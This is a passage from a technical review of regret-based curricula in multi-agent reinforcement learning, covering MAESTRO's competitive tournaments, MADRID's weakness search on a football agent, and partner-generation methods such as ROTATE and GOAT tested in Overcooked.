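Nobody has proved that MAESTRO reaches an equilibrium, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave the conditions for this as an open question. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that earlier single-agent methods have the same weakness. The original analysis of PAIRED treats the student as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, which makes the game a table of payoffs. In practice, the student and PAIRED's teacher both adjust the weights of neural networks. There is little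 theoretical assurance that training will converge in games of that kind, and Monette and colleagues consider it unlikely.

Monette and colleagues give a convergence proof for their own method, but it covers only a single agent and a fixed set of levels. The teacher keeps a probability for each level and raises it when the student's regret there is high. It also gets a bonus for spreading its choices across levels instead of concentrating on one. The teacher learns much faster than the student, so it can keep up as the student changes. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the teacher and student come close to a first-order equilibrium at some point in training, meaning that neither can gain much by making a small adjustment.

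This would extend to pairs if the co-players stay frozen and the list of pairs doesn't change, because a frozen co-player is part of the environment. MAESTRO violates the second condition whenever it adds a co-player or replaces a stored level. The method also scores every level before each update, so five co-players with 1,000 levels each would require scoring 5,000 pairs.

A first-order equilibrium is also weaker than what the minimax-regret argument needs. The student may be unable to improve through small changes even though a very different policy would have a much lower maximum regret. In LaserTag, for instance, a student that always charges at its opponent might have to get worse before it could learn to wait in ambush. The proof assumes that the teacher knows the true regret, which Monette and colleagues acknowledge is generally unavailable. In their experiments, they dropped some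 of the theory's assumptions because the method performed better without them. It outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

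## Evidence on unseen opponents in competitive games

The theory gives little information about students from real training runs, so the evidence for MAESTRO is mainly experimental. In 2023, its students had the best average results in tournaments against students from six other methods, on levels that none of them had trained on. But these opponents had all been trained in similar ways, and none had trained against the finished MAESTRO students to find their weaknesses.

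### The 2023 tournaments

Samvelyan and colleagues built the six rival methods by pairing one of two ways to choose levels (domain randomisation or Robust PLR) with one of three ways to choose opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play). For each method, they trained ten students in LaserTag and five in MultiCarRacing, each from a different random seed. They report runs of about 1 billion game steps in LaserTag and 40 million in racing.

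The test levels were 13 hand-made LaserTag maps, including arenas, corridors, mazes and grids of rooms, and 21 tracks from a Formula 1 benchmark. For each pair of methods, every student from one played every student from the other five times on each level, for a total of 6,500 games per pair in LaserTag and 2,625 in racing. A method's round-robin return is its average return over the games against all its rivals, of which there were 39,000 in LaserTag. But these games involved only ten students per method, and the error bars reflect the differences between those students.

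In LaserTag, MAESTRO had the highest round-robin return at the end of training. Self-play methods led early on, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to more frequent policy updates. Unlike stored copies, which stay fixed, a self-play opponent improves with every update.

*Maestro Open Ended Environment Design for Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives its results in charts without tables, but the axis labels show roughly how large the differences were. The labels for the final LaserTag returns run from −0.10 to 0.10. A return of 0.1 means ten more wins than losses in 100 games, so MAESTRO's lead was probably modest. The lead also varied by level. The labels run from −0.3 to 0.2 on one corridor map but only from −0.10 to 0.05 on one of the mazes, so no method can have been far ahead there.

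In racing, MAESTRO had the highest average return, beat each of the six rivals over the full set of tracks and spent less time on the grass. Methods using PLR did better than those using domain randomisation. The axis labels for round-robin returns stop at 400 points. Two evenly matched cars that both covered nearly the whole track would earn close to 750 points each before time penalties, so even the best students probably missed many tiles or drove slowly.

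Racing returns also reflect both driving skill and skill against an opponent. A car that stays on an unfamiliar track and drives fast will earn points against almost any opponent. The time on grass suggests that MAESTRO's students were better drivers, which would explain at least part of their lead. Win rates, which count the car with the higher return as the winner, measure competition more directly, but a better driver will also win more races. Testing each student alone on the tracks would have helped separate the two skills.

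All methods had the same number of student updates, but Robust PLR and MAESTRO also play extra games to score new levels. Domain randomisation doesn't, so its students probably played about half as many games in total. With equal numbers of games, the gap between MAESTRO and domain randomisation might have been smaller. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between MAESTRO and the PLR methods.

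### What each comparison isolates

The six rival methods form a grid, so some pairs differ in only one respect. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two variants of MAESTRO in LaserTag, with ten students each. One chose co-players at random, and the other chose them by the student's win rate, as in prioritised fictitious self-play.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| PLR and domain randomisation, with the same rule for opponents | How the teacher chooses levels |
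| Two rules for opponents, with the same rule for levels | How the teacher chooses opponents |
| MAESTRO and PLR with prioritised fictitious self-play | Separate level buffers, and regret instead of win rate for choosing opponents |
| MAESTRO and its random variant | Whether the student meets some co-players more often than others |
| MAESTRO and its win-rate variant | Regret or win rate as the signal for choosing co-players |

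MAESTRO learned faster than both variants and did better against them in head-to-head games. The labels for these returns run from −0.2 to 0.2, so its lead was probably never much more than 20 wins per 100 games.

The result for the win-rate variant is the more informative of the two, because that variant also concentrates on difficult opponents. But a win rate averages over levels, so an old co-player that the student beats on almost every map gets few games, even if the student plays badly against it in one maze. MAESTRO ranks the co-player by that one maze, so the student meets it more often. The experiment supports MAESTRO's way of choosing co-players, at least in LaserTag.

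Neither variant tests the effect of the separate buffers, since both still store levels separately for each co-player. Measuring that effect would require a version of MAESTRO with one shared buffer. A match between the random variant and PLR with fictitious self-play would come close, because both draw their opponents uniformly from past copies, but the published ablation compares the variants only with MAESTRO. The tournaments therefore support MAESTRO as a whole more strongly than the idea of storing levels and co-players as pairs.

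### Students trained on a single level

Samvelyan and colleagues also matched MAESTRO against specialists, each trained on one test level for the same number of updates. The levels were four LaserTag maps (ruins, four rooms, an empty arena and an easy corridor) and the British, Belgian and Spanish race tracks. MAESTRO's students had never seen these levels, but on average they beat the specialists in both games. In racing, the labels for the average win rate stop at 0.6, which suggests that MAESTRO won about six races in ten.

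Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of MAESTRO's training, which they say makes its students better against unfamiliar opponents. A specialist has trained on the map but may have adapted too closely to the few opponents it met there. Easier exploration is another, simpler possible explanation, especially in LaserTag, where the only reward comes from a tag. An agent that trains only on one difficult map may rarely meet its opponent at first and so learn slowly, while a student that trains on many maps will get some easy ones. The researchers mention exploration as one of the problems that environment design could help with.

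The comparison shows that training on many levels can be more effective than practice on the test level. Students trained with the other six methods did not play the specialists, so the comparison does not establish that a joint curriculum is necessary for this. Students trained on random levels might have beaten the specialists too.

The specialists are also the opponents in the experiments most like the theorem's co-player, which knows the level in advance. The paper's appendix describes that co-player as a specialist that has played the level many times. But the theorem also assumes that the co-player is a best response to the student, and the specialists had never practised against MAESTRO's students.

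### What "unseen opponent" meant

In the tournaments, an unseen opponent was a fully trained student from another method. Each student had trained against current or past versions of itself and had never played that opponent, so the test was harder than a match against its own past copies. The opponents were familiar in most other respects, because within each game all the students had the same network design, learned with PPO, received the same rewards and trained on levels from the same generator.

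Students with so much in common are likely to share habits and blind spots, which matches between them would not reveal. Hand-written bots, agents trained with another algorithm or human players would probably behave more differently. Samvelyan and colleagues used none of these, so the results are weak evidence of how the students would fare against people.

Each tournament game also combined a new opponent with a new level. A student might lose because it could not navigate the maze or because it had never faced such an aggressive opponent, and the returns would look the same. Testing new opponents on levels like those in training, and familiar opponents on the hand-made levels, would separate the two causes. The published results support a claim about performance on new pairs of opponent and level, which a joint curriculum is meant to improve, but they don't show how much of the improvement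 comes from playing better against new opponents.

The most important missing opponent is an exploiter, an agent trained specifically to beat another agent. Daniel Bairamian's profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes how successful systems for Dota 2 and StarCraft II train their main agents alongside past versions and exploiters, which learn counter-strategies to the main agents. This takes a lot of computation and time. Minimax Exploiter, the method presented on the page, reduces both by using knowledge of the opponent.

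MAESTRO avoids this computation during training, but researchers could still use exploiters for testing. Training ten LaserTag students with each of the seven methods took about 490 GPU-days in total. Training one exploiter for a full run against each finished student would take about another 490.

### Why a tournament can't measure worst-case robustness

Minimax regret depends on the environment and co-player pair where the student falls furthest short of the best achievable return, while a round-robin return is an average, so the two can rank students differently. Suppose students X and Y each play six rivals, three trained with domain randomisation and three with PLR.

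| | Return against each of the three domain-randomisation rivals | Return against each of the three PLR rivals | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student X | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.15 | −0.1 |
| Student Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

X wins the tournament by exploiting the weaker rivals, although it loses to half the field and Y is unbeaten. The ranking of the same students also depends on which rivals take part. If two of the domain-randomisation rivals drop out, X's average falls to 0.025 while Y's stays at 0.1, so Y overtakes X.

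An opponent can also be dangerous without playing well. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack on KataGo, the leading Go program, in which researchers trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against it. Amateurs easily defeat these adversaries, which beat KataGo only by drawing it into serious blunders. In a tournament that also included amateurs, KataGo would probably have come first and the adversary near the bottom. KataGo's average result would not show that it almost always loses to one of the weakest players.

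Regret-based training can produce this pattern. In the two-move counterexample to MAESTRO's theorem, the student would do well in a tournament against careless rivals but lose on average to an opponent that never makes the careless move.

Even the lowest return in a tournament would not reveal the largest regret, because regret also depends on what a best response to the same opponent would have earned. An exploiter is used to estimate how much the student can lose. On a symmetric level, Nash play loses nothing on average, so any average loss to an exploiter reveals a weakness in the student, but an exploiter's failure to win doesn't prove that the student has no weakness.

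### Searching for a football team's weaknesses

The 2024 study replaced the tournament with MADRID, a method that searches for starting positions where another policy would have done better than a given finished policy. The study applied it to TiZero, a team of agents for Google Research Football, a simulated version of eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, with self-play and a hand-made curriculum, and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin.

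A level in this study is a starting position, consisting of the coordinates of the ball and 20 outfield players. (The game's own software controls the goalkeepers.) Samvelyan and colleagues compared TiZero with 51 reference teams: 48 versions saved during its training and three built-in bots. They estimated TiZero's regret as

regret ≈ V^θ(reference, TiZero) − V^θ(TiZero, TiZero)

where V^θ is the first team's average result from position θ, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. Both terms have TiZero as the opponent. If the reference team scores from a position where TiZero fails to score against itself, the estimate is 1. Since a best response does at least as well as any reference team, the true regret can't be lower than this difference, apart from sampling error.

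The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps one starting position per cell for each reference team, which makes 8,160 in total. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored position and its reference team.
2. It shifts the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. It plays four short games for each of the two pairings and estimates the regret.
4. It stores the new position if its cell is empty or holds one with lower estimated regret.

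The search uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best result for each cell, so it returns weaknesses from all over the pitch instead of many versions of the same one. A game lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

On random starting positions, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero, meaning that TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams. This average alone would not have revealed a problem. But on about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. The reference teams scored against TiZero in about 70% of the games from these positions, and most of the other games ended without a goal. In one position the estimated regret was 1.75, close to the maximum of 2, because the reference team usually scored while TiZero usually conceded when playing itself.

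The positions also revealed specific mistakes. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk slowly past three defenders and score. They also shot from narrow angles and tended not to pass to better-placed teammates. The built-in bots regularly made such passes. This shows the value of including opponents from outside the student's own training history, which MAESTRO does not do.

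MADRID's regret estimates probably overstate the weaknesses somewhat, because football in this simulator involves chance and the search keeps the highest of many noisy estimates. If both teams are equally likely to score first from some position, whoever is playing, the true regret is zero, but with four games per pairing there is a 14% chance of an estimate of 1 or more. A search through many such positions would soon store one with an inflated estimate. Replaying the stored positions with fresh games would correct for this. The repeated mistakes, such as passing to offside players, are harder to explain by luck.

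The study tests levels and opponents together, since each match shows how TiZero performs against a particular reference team from a particular position. But the reference teams are fixed, so MADRID can't discover new tactics the way a trained exploiter can. The adversaries trained against KataGo did learn new tactics, but in a game that always starts from the same board. A fuller test would train exploiters while searching for levels that suit them.

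TiZero's failures show that a policy can beat earlier methods convincingly and still have serious weaknesses in particular situations. They are not evidence against MAESTRO, because TiZero did not train with a regret-based joint curriculum. The same search would work in LaserTag, with wall density and grid size in place of the ball's position and the rival methods' students as reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest training the target further on the positions that MADRID finds, which would make those positions a curriculum, but they leave this to future work.

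### Competitive work since 2024

A brief search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that repeats MAESTRO's tournaments or extends its joint curriculum to competitive games with more than two players. In the thesis, Samvelyan repeats the 2023 experiments and still lists games with more players as future work. He turns to football partly because MAESTRO is designed for two-player zero-sum games.

One obstacle to such an extension is the number of opponent combinations. Each game has three opponents, and the difficulty of a level may depend on all of them. If their starting positions are interchangeable and a policy can appear more than once, five stored policies give 35 possible groups and ten give 220. Keeping 1,000 levels for each of the 220 groups would require storing up to 220,000 levels. With λ = 0.1, each group other than the top one would appear in less than one game in 2,000. A practical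 version would probably have to share levels between similar groups or predict a group's regret from its members.

The 2023 results also predate the criticism of MaxMC and PVL. MAESTRO's students did well despite the weaknesses of these scores, so better scores might increase their lead. But better scores might also help the rival methods that use PLR, which relied on the same ones.

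## Choosing cooperative partners by regret

In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. A good student works well with partners it has never met, but self-play prepares it poorly for this. An agent trained with a copy of itself can settle on a habit, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen counter, and then get in the way of a partner with a different habit. Several methods therefore keep the level fixed and use regret to choose the student's partners. Researchers test most of these methods in Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen and typically earn 20 points for each dish they deliver.

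### Cooperative regret

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, apply the usual definition of regret to a student π and a partner π′ on a fixed level. The resulting cooperative regret also depends on the state s from which play starts:

regret(π, π′, s) = V(s | π′, BR(π′)) − V(s | π′, π)

where BR(π′) is the best response to the partner and V is the team's expected return from s.

When the partners and their probabilities are fixed, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected return. Suppose the student meets partners A and B equally often, and a best response would earn 100 with A and 40 with B. The average best-response return is 70 whatever the student does, so the student's expected regret is 70 minus its average return.

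Regret therefore affects only the choice of partners. If the student earns 70 of a possible 100 with partner A and 20 of a possible 40 with partner B, a teacher that looks for low returns picks B. A teacher that looks for high regret picks A, because the student falls 30 points short with A and only 20 short with B.

Wang and colleagues want to prepare the student for partners whose identity and frequency nobody knows in advance. They therefore aim for minimax regret over all competent partners, meaning those that can earn a return of at least K when paired with a best response. A student with zero regret for every such partner would also earn the highest possible return with any mixture of them, but such a student may not exist.

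### How regret can reward sabotage

The restriction to competent partners is needed because a partner can cause high regret without being useful for practice. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the student picks a row, the partner picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays A | 5 | 1 |
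| Student plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 and the regret is zero. If the partner plays Y, the team earns at most 1, but the regret is positive if the student ever plays B. A teacher that maximises regret therefore chooses the partner that plays Y, even though it is the worse teammate for every possible student. Maximising regret rules out partners with whom the student can achieve nothing, but it can still select poor partners with whom the student could do slightly better.

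The problem is worse in games with many steps, because the partner can behave differently depending on what has happened so far. For example, a cook might work well as long as the other cook walks clockwise, but block the serving counter for the rest of the game after one step the other way. The best response to this cook is to walk clockwise, which earns 100. A student that walks anticlockwise earns 0, so its regret is 100. The student can't raise its score after the first wrong step, so it gets very little feedback to learn from. In a variant called a handshake, the partner cooperates only with agents that give a particular signal.

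Wang and colleagues call this sabotage and define it as a property of the partner's training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if the partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the student, so that no other agent could do well from those states either. Their example is a robot cook that stops for the rest of the game whenever someone comes too close. The robot might have learned this from an objective that puts safety first or from one that rewards it for the student's regret, and only the second case would count as sabotage.

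A low return with the student doesn't prove that a partner is sabotaging the game, because the partner may be following a convention that the student doesn't know but another agent could follow. A teacher should look for partners with such conventions. Methods that generate levels don't usually face this problem, because they set only the initial situation and the rules of the game then stay the same, whereas a partner keeps acting until the end.

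### Regret that no policy can remove

Even partners that never sabotage anything can leave the student with unavoidable regret. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents simultaneously take one of two objects each and succeed only if they take different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The best response to each partner always succeeds, but the student doesn't know which partner it has met.

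If success is worth 1 and the student takes the first object with probability p, its regret is p with the first partner and 1 − p with the second. The student minimises its worst-case regret by setting p = 0.5, which leaves a regret of 0.5 with each partner. A teacher that maximises regret would keep supplying these two partners, although the student has nothing left to learn from them.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that in single-agent training this can stop progress elsewhere. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look the same to the student, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, so the student can do no better than guess, which leaves a regret of 1 in both mazes. In ordinary mazes the regret is never above 0.9. Once the student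 guesses evenly, the teacher offers only the T-shaped mazes, and the student stops improving in the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The student already has a minimax-regret policy, so the equilibrium guarantee holds even if the student does very badly in ordinary mazes.

The same thing can happen with partners. If the object task had a third partner that put its object on the table before the student chose, the student could succeed with this partner every time. If the student currently succeeds in 60% of games with it, the student's regret is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for each of the other partners. The teacher therefore never picks the third partner, so the student never learns to look at the table.

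Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. Some levels show the student the correct lever and others hide it, and the rewards are ten times as large when it is hidden. Robust PLR, scoring levels by their exact regret, trained the student almost entirely on levels with the lever hidden. The student then did badly even when it could see the answer. A student trained with the researchers' method, ReMiDi, solved all the levels that showed the lever and did as well as the Robust PLR student on the others, where both were right about once in 64 tries.

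ReMiDi first trains the student for minimax regret. It then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels already used, and starts a new round with only the levels that the student can tell apart from these. This would be harder if only the partners varied and the level stayed the same, because the partners may all look the same until they act. The student would have to make the same opening moves with all of them, so ReMiDi could improve only its behaviour after the partners start to act differently.

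It is less clear how often stagnation occurs in practice. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce it, and say that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level, and another is that rough regret estimates don't keep selecting the same levels. Cooperative games are more prone to stagnation because partners often have conflicting conventions, and no single opening move suits all of them.

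Longer games reduce the problem if the student can remember what its partner did. If the two agents repeat the object task ten times and the partner never changes its habit, the student has to guess only in the first round. Its expected regret is still 0.5, but out of 10 possible successes instead of 1. For this reason, Wang and colleagues give their student a memory of the episode so far.

### How ROTATE generates partners

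ROTATE alternates between making a new partner and training the student. In the first phase, ROTATE freezes the student and trains a partner from scratch to raise the student's regret. Alongside the partner, it trains a second agent to be the partner's best response. It then adds the partner to the population. In the second phase, the student trains with partners from the population to maximize its return. In the next round, ROTATE trains a new partner to expose weaknesses in the improved student.

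To discourage sabotage, ROTATE measures regret from states in the middle of the game as well as from the start. Half of these mid-game states come from the partner's games with the student, and half from its games with its best response. From both kinds of state, the partner continues the game with the student and, separately, with its best response.

Once the cook has blocked the counter after a wrong step, the best response also fails when it takes over, so the regret from that state is zero and the cook gains nothing there by blocking. A handshake fails because the student sometimes takes over after the best response has already given the partner the signal. If the partner then cooperates with anyone, the student does well and the regret is low.

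This procedure needs a simulator that can restart from any state, or a game in which one agent can replace another halfway through. Replacement is awkward when each agent sees only part of its surroundings, because the new agent lacks the memory of the one it replaces. In a limited-view version of a foraging game, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the full state and gave its estimates to all the agents. The student's mean return was 0.89, compared with 0.75 when each agent relied on its own memory.

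ROTATE also rewards the partner directly for being competent, by adding λ times its return with its best response to the objective. (This λ is separate from the earlier settings with the same name.) The 2026 revision of the paper proves two lower bounds on competence. The first applies when ROTATE measures regret only from the start of the game:

best-response return ≥ λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min

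R_max is the highest return any team could earn, and R_min is the lowest return the student could earn with any partner. If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, a weight of 1 guarantees that the partner can earn at least 50 when paired with its best response, and a weight of 3 guarantees at least 75. Guaranteeing 90 requires a weight of 9.

To prove the bound, let v be the best-response return of the partner that ROTATE generates. A partner with a best-response return of 100 scores at least 100λ on the objective, because regret is never negative. ROTATE's partner maximises the objective, so it scores at least as much. The student's return is at least 0, so this partner's regret is at most v and its score is at most v + λv. Therefore v(1 + λ) ≥ 100λ, which gives the bound. In the small game with columns X and Y, any weight above ¼ makes the partner choose X.

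But the first bound doesn't prevent sabotage. The cook that blocks the counter still earns 100 with its best response, because the best response never takes the wrong step. The second bound therefore applies to the average best-response return from the states visited in training, with one weight for states reached with the student and another for states reached with the best response. If the highest possible average is 100 and the student's lowest is 0, setting both weights to 1 again guarantees at least 50, and setting both to 3 guarantees at least 75.

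Because the bound applies to an average over both kinds of state, a partner can satisfy it while being somewhat weak from the student's states, which matter most. With both weights at 3, for example, it could earn 100 from the best response's states and only 50 from the student's. The bound also assumes that the partner maximises the objective exactly, which training a neural network doesn't ensure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that more competent partners produce better students.

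### Why ROTATE draws stored partners uniformly

MAESTRO gives most of its games to the co-player with the highest regret score, whereas ROTATE gives every stored partner the same probability. Wang and colleagues chose equal probabilities mainly because of irreducible regret. If the population contained the two partners from the object task, a teacher that favoured high regret would give them most of the games, and the student's learning could stall.

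Uniform sampling still challenges the student, because the generator can produce a new partner with any convention the student handles badly. It also keeps older partners in training. Choosing the worst stored partner as well would make both the new and the old partners depend on the student's current weaknesses, and the student might cycle between conventions, forgetting one as it learns another. Wang and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

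The student did worse with unseen partners in five of six tasks when it trained only with the newest partner instead of a population that kept earlier partners.

### Tests of ROTATE

Wang and colleagues first tested whether ROTATE prevents sabotage. In their sabotage game, two agents each choose H, T or S at every step, for up to five steps. H and T allow the team to cooperate in two different ways. If either agent chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends. The game has 341 possible situations before it ends (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256), because each step without S has four possible outcomes.

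When the partner maximised regret from the start of the game only, it was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of these situations. ROTATE's partner almost never chose S in any of them. Adding the competence reward to ordinary regret lowered the probability of S, but it still averaged 21% even with a weight of 5. When regret was measured from visited states, a weight of 3 on the states reached with the student was enough to bring the probability of S to zero.

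The main tests used five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. In each task, the student played with 9 to 13 partners it had not encountered in training. Some were hand-written, some were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and some came from BRDiv, a method that generates partners that work badly with each other's teammates. Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods, with six training runs for each.

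The table gives the average return for ROTATE and the best of the other methods. The last column gives the return of ROTATE's students with their worst partner, as a share of the estimated best-response return.

| Task | ROTATE | Best other method | ROTATE with its worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of apples) | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 79% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 34% |
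| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 56% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 39% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 42% |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 47% |

ROTATE was best in five of the six tasks, though its lead varied a lot. It delivered 1.5 more dishes per game than CoMeDi in Cramped Room, but less than 0.2 more in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. CoMeDi also trains partners that differ from each other and rewards cooperation from states in the middle of a game, which may explain why it came close.

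ROTATE also had the best result with its worst partner in the same five tasks. But in four of the six tasks, its students earned less than half of what a best response could have earned with that partner. Some of this regret may be unavoidable, since the partners follow different conventions, but the experiments don't show how much.

The exception, Asymmetric Advantages, is a kitchen in which each cook has everything needed to work alone. Minimax Return trains partners to make the team's return as low as possible, so its students learn not to depend on anyone, which works well in that kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Level-Based Foraging, where agents have to work together, it did worse than any other method, and its students collected only 19% of the apples in the foraging task.

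It is less certain that measuring regret from visited states explains ROTATE's lead in these games. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that measured regret only from the start but kept the competence reward. This version did better in most tasks than regret from the start alone, and came closer to the full method in four of the six. They conclude that the simpler bound is enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks. The best evidence for using visited states is therefore the sabotage game, which they built to expose the problem.

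Larger weights on partner competence gave the student the best results in three tasks, but intermediate weights worked best in the other three. A very cooperative partner may adapt to whatever the student does, so the student learns little about unfamiliar conventions.

ROTATE's regret estimates depend on how good its trained best responses are. To check them, Wang and colleagues trained new best responses to five Counter Circuit partners for twice as long. The returns differed by only 0.9 points on average, but by much more for some partners. With one partner, the new agent earned 137 points and the original earned 113, so ROTATE had underestimated the regret by at least about 23 points. With another, the new agent earned 149 and the original earned 178. These differences are large compared with the student's estimated regret in Counter Circuit, which usually peaked between 25 and 50 points.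 In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimate stayed negative after the eighth round, so the supposed best response did worse than the student.

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE with programs trained to imitate recorded human players in the five kitchens, not with people. With these partners, ROTATE's students earned 61% to 87% of what the imitators earned with copies of themselves. No other method did significantly better in any kitchen, and each of the strongest alternatives did very badly in at least one.

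### Weighting a fixed set of partners

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) start with a fixed set of partners and adjust how often the student meets each one, rather than generating new partners during training. They call the approach minimax-Bayes because the student prepares for the worst possible prior, meaning the probability distribution over partners that would hurt it most. The scenarios also include games in which the student plays with copies of itself.

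They tried two versions of the teacher. One shifts probability towards partners with whom the student earns little, and the other towards partners with whom the student has high regret. In both, the student tries to raise its return with the current mixture of partners, which also lowers its regret for that mixture, as in the example with partners A and B. The versions therefore differ only in how the teacher chooses partners.

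At equilibrium, the first version guarantees a minimum return with any mixture of the training partners, and the second guarantees a maximum regret. Villin and colleagues extend both guarantees to unseen partners that behave much like a training partner. If the difference in action probabilities is below ε, the guaranteed return falls by at most

εT²r / 2

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest possible reward in one step. The bound on regret rises by up to twice this amount. These limits are very loose. In their three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, ε is 0.5 and r is 5, so the guaranteed return could fall by 11.25 points. The student's worst-case return on the training partners was only 3, and no return in the game can be below 0, so the extended guarantee says nothing.

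The version based on returns has a practical advantage, because it doesn't need a best response to each partner. But if one partner makes success impossible, the teacher can keep choosing that partner forever. Villin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the student's behaviour always makes some difference to its return. This condition is weak, because a partner with whom the student can earn only 0 or 1 satisfies it, and the teacher would still prefer this partner to one with whom the student earns 40 out of a possible 100.

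A similar thing happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, and mutual cooperation gives both players more reward than mutual defection. The players' rewards can differ, so the game is not fully cooperative. The partner that gives the student the lowest return always defects, and the student whose partners were chosen for low returns learned mostly to defect. It met too few cooperative partners to learn how to play with them. With 512 unseen partners, its largest regret was 9.0, compared with 4.35 for the student whose partners were chosen by regret. But its average return was higher, 8.34 compared with 7.96.

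In two kitchens, the version based on returns did better on most measures. The table compares both versions with a student that met all its training partners equally often. The test partners came from a second population, trained separately from the first.

| How the teacher chose partners | Average return | Return with the worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return | 196 | 66 | 266 |
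| High regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Uniformly | 151 | 34 | 327 |

With another set of partners, from the Melting Pot benchmark for multi-agent cooperation, choosing by regret did worse even on regret, with a maximum of 187 compared with 118 for the student trained on low returns. Villin and colleagues suggest that their best responses may have been too inaccurate, since they trained each one for only 10 million steps. The evidence is limited, with three training runs per method, but it suggests that a simple measure of return can be more useful than a poor estimate of regret, at least when all the partners have learned to cook and none is hopeless.

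Both versions did better than uniform sampling, which ROTATE uses. The two results may be compatible. Villin and colleagues made all their partners in advance, so choosing among them was the only way to focus on the student's weaknesses. ROTATE already targets those weaknesses when it generates a partner. Nobody has yet tested ROTATE's population with Villin and colleagues' sampling method.

*Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced COLE, which also focuses on difficult partners but estimates neither regret nor a worst-case mixture. Instead, it favours stored strategies that coordinate badly with the rest of the population. In Wang and colleagues' tests, COLE performed worse than ROTATE in all six tasks.

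### Searching a generative model of partners

Another way to prevent sabotage is to limit which partners a teacher can create. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT). GOAT builds on a model of partner behaviour from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

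The model learns from 100,000 recorded games between simulated agents that cooperate. It compresses each game into a short list of numbers and learns to reproduce the agents' actions from that list. A new list produces a new partner, which may combine habits from several of the original agents. Chaudhary and colleagues freeze the model and train an adversary to pick the numbers that give the student the highest regret. The adversary can choose among the partners the model can imitate, but it can't teach them to sabotage. This protection depends on the recorded games, and habits missing from them may also be missing from the student's training.

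GOAT estimates regret as the partner's return with a copy of itself minus its return with the student. This avoids training a best response, but a partner's copy can be a poor teammate. In the two-object task, a partner that always takes the first object fails every time with its copy, although a best response would always succeed. GOAT's estimate would be zero or negative, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing this partner. The same would apply to a cook that fetches onions but never serves a dish. GOAT may therefore avoid some partners with irreducible regret, but also specialists from whom the student could learn a complementary role.

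Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a version whose adversary looked for partners that gave the lowest return. It concentrated on one small group of partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The regret-based adversary moved on to different partners as the student improved, and its student did better. Villin and colleagues found the opposite in their kitchens. One likely reason is that GOAT's model can produce partners that do nothing useful, whereas Villin and colleagues' fixed set consisted of trained cooks.

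In a test of GOAT with people, forty participants each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent in each round. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, GOAT's score was not significantly different from that of GAMMA, the earlier method by Liang and colleagues, possibly because both were close to the best achievable score. In a harder kitchen, where players can make soup from either onions or tomatoes, GOAT's score was 38% higher than the previous best.

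GAMMA draws partners at random from the same kind of model, so the result in the harder kitchen supports searching for the student's weaknesses. It doesn't show that regret is the best guide for that search, because people didn't play with any agent trained against the adversary that looked for low returns.

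## Joint curricula in cooperative games

ROTATE and GOAT prepare a student for new partners in a kitchen it has already trained in. A joint curriculum should also prepare it for new kitchens. Studies of this harder task reach different conclusions about whether the teacher should select for high regret, low return or uncertain outcomes. Some of the best results come from choosing both the kitchen and the partner at random.

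### Overcooked and the test of new partners in new kitchens

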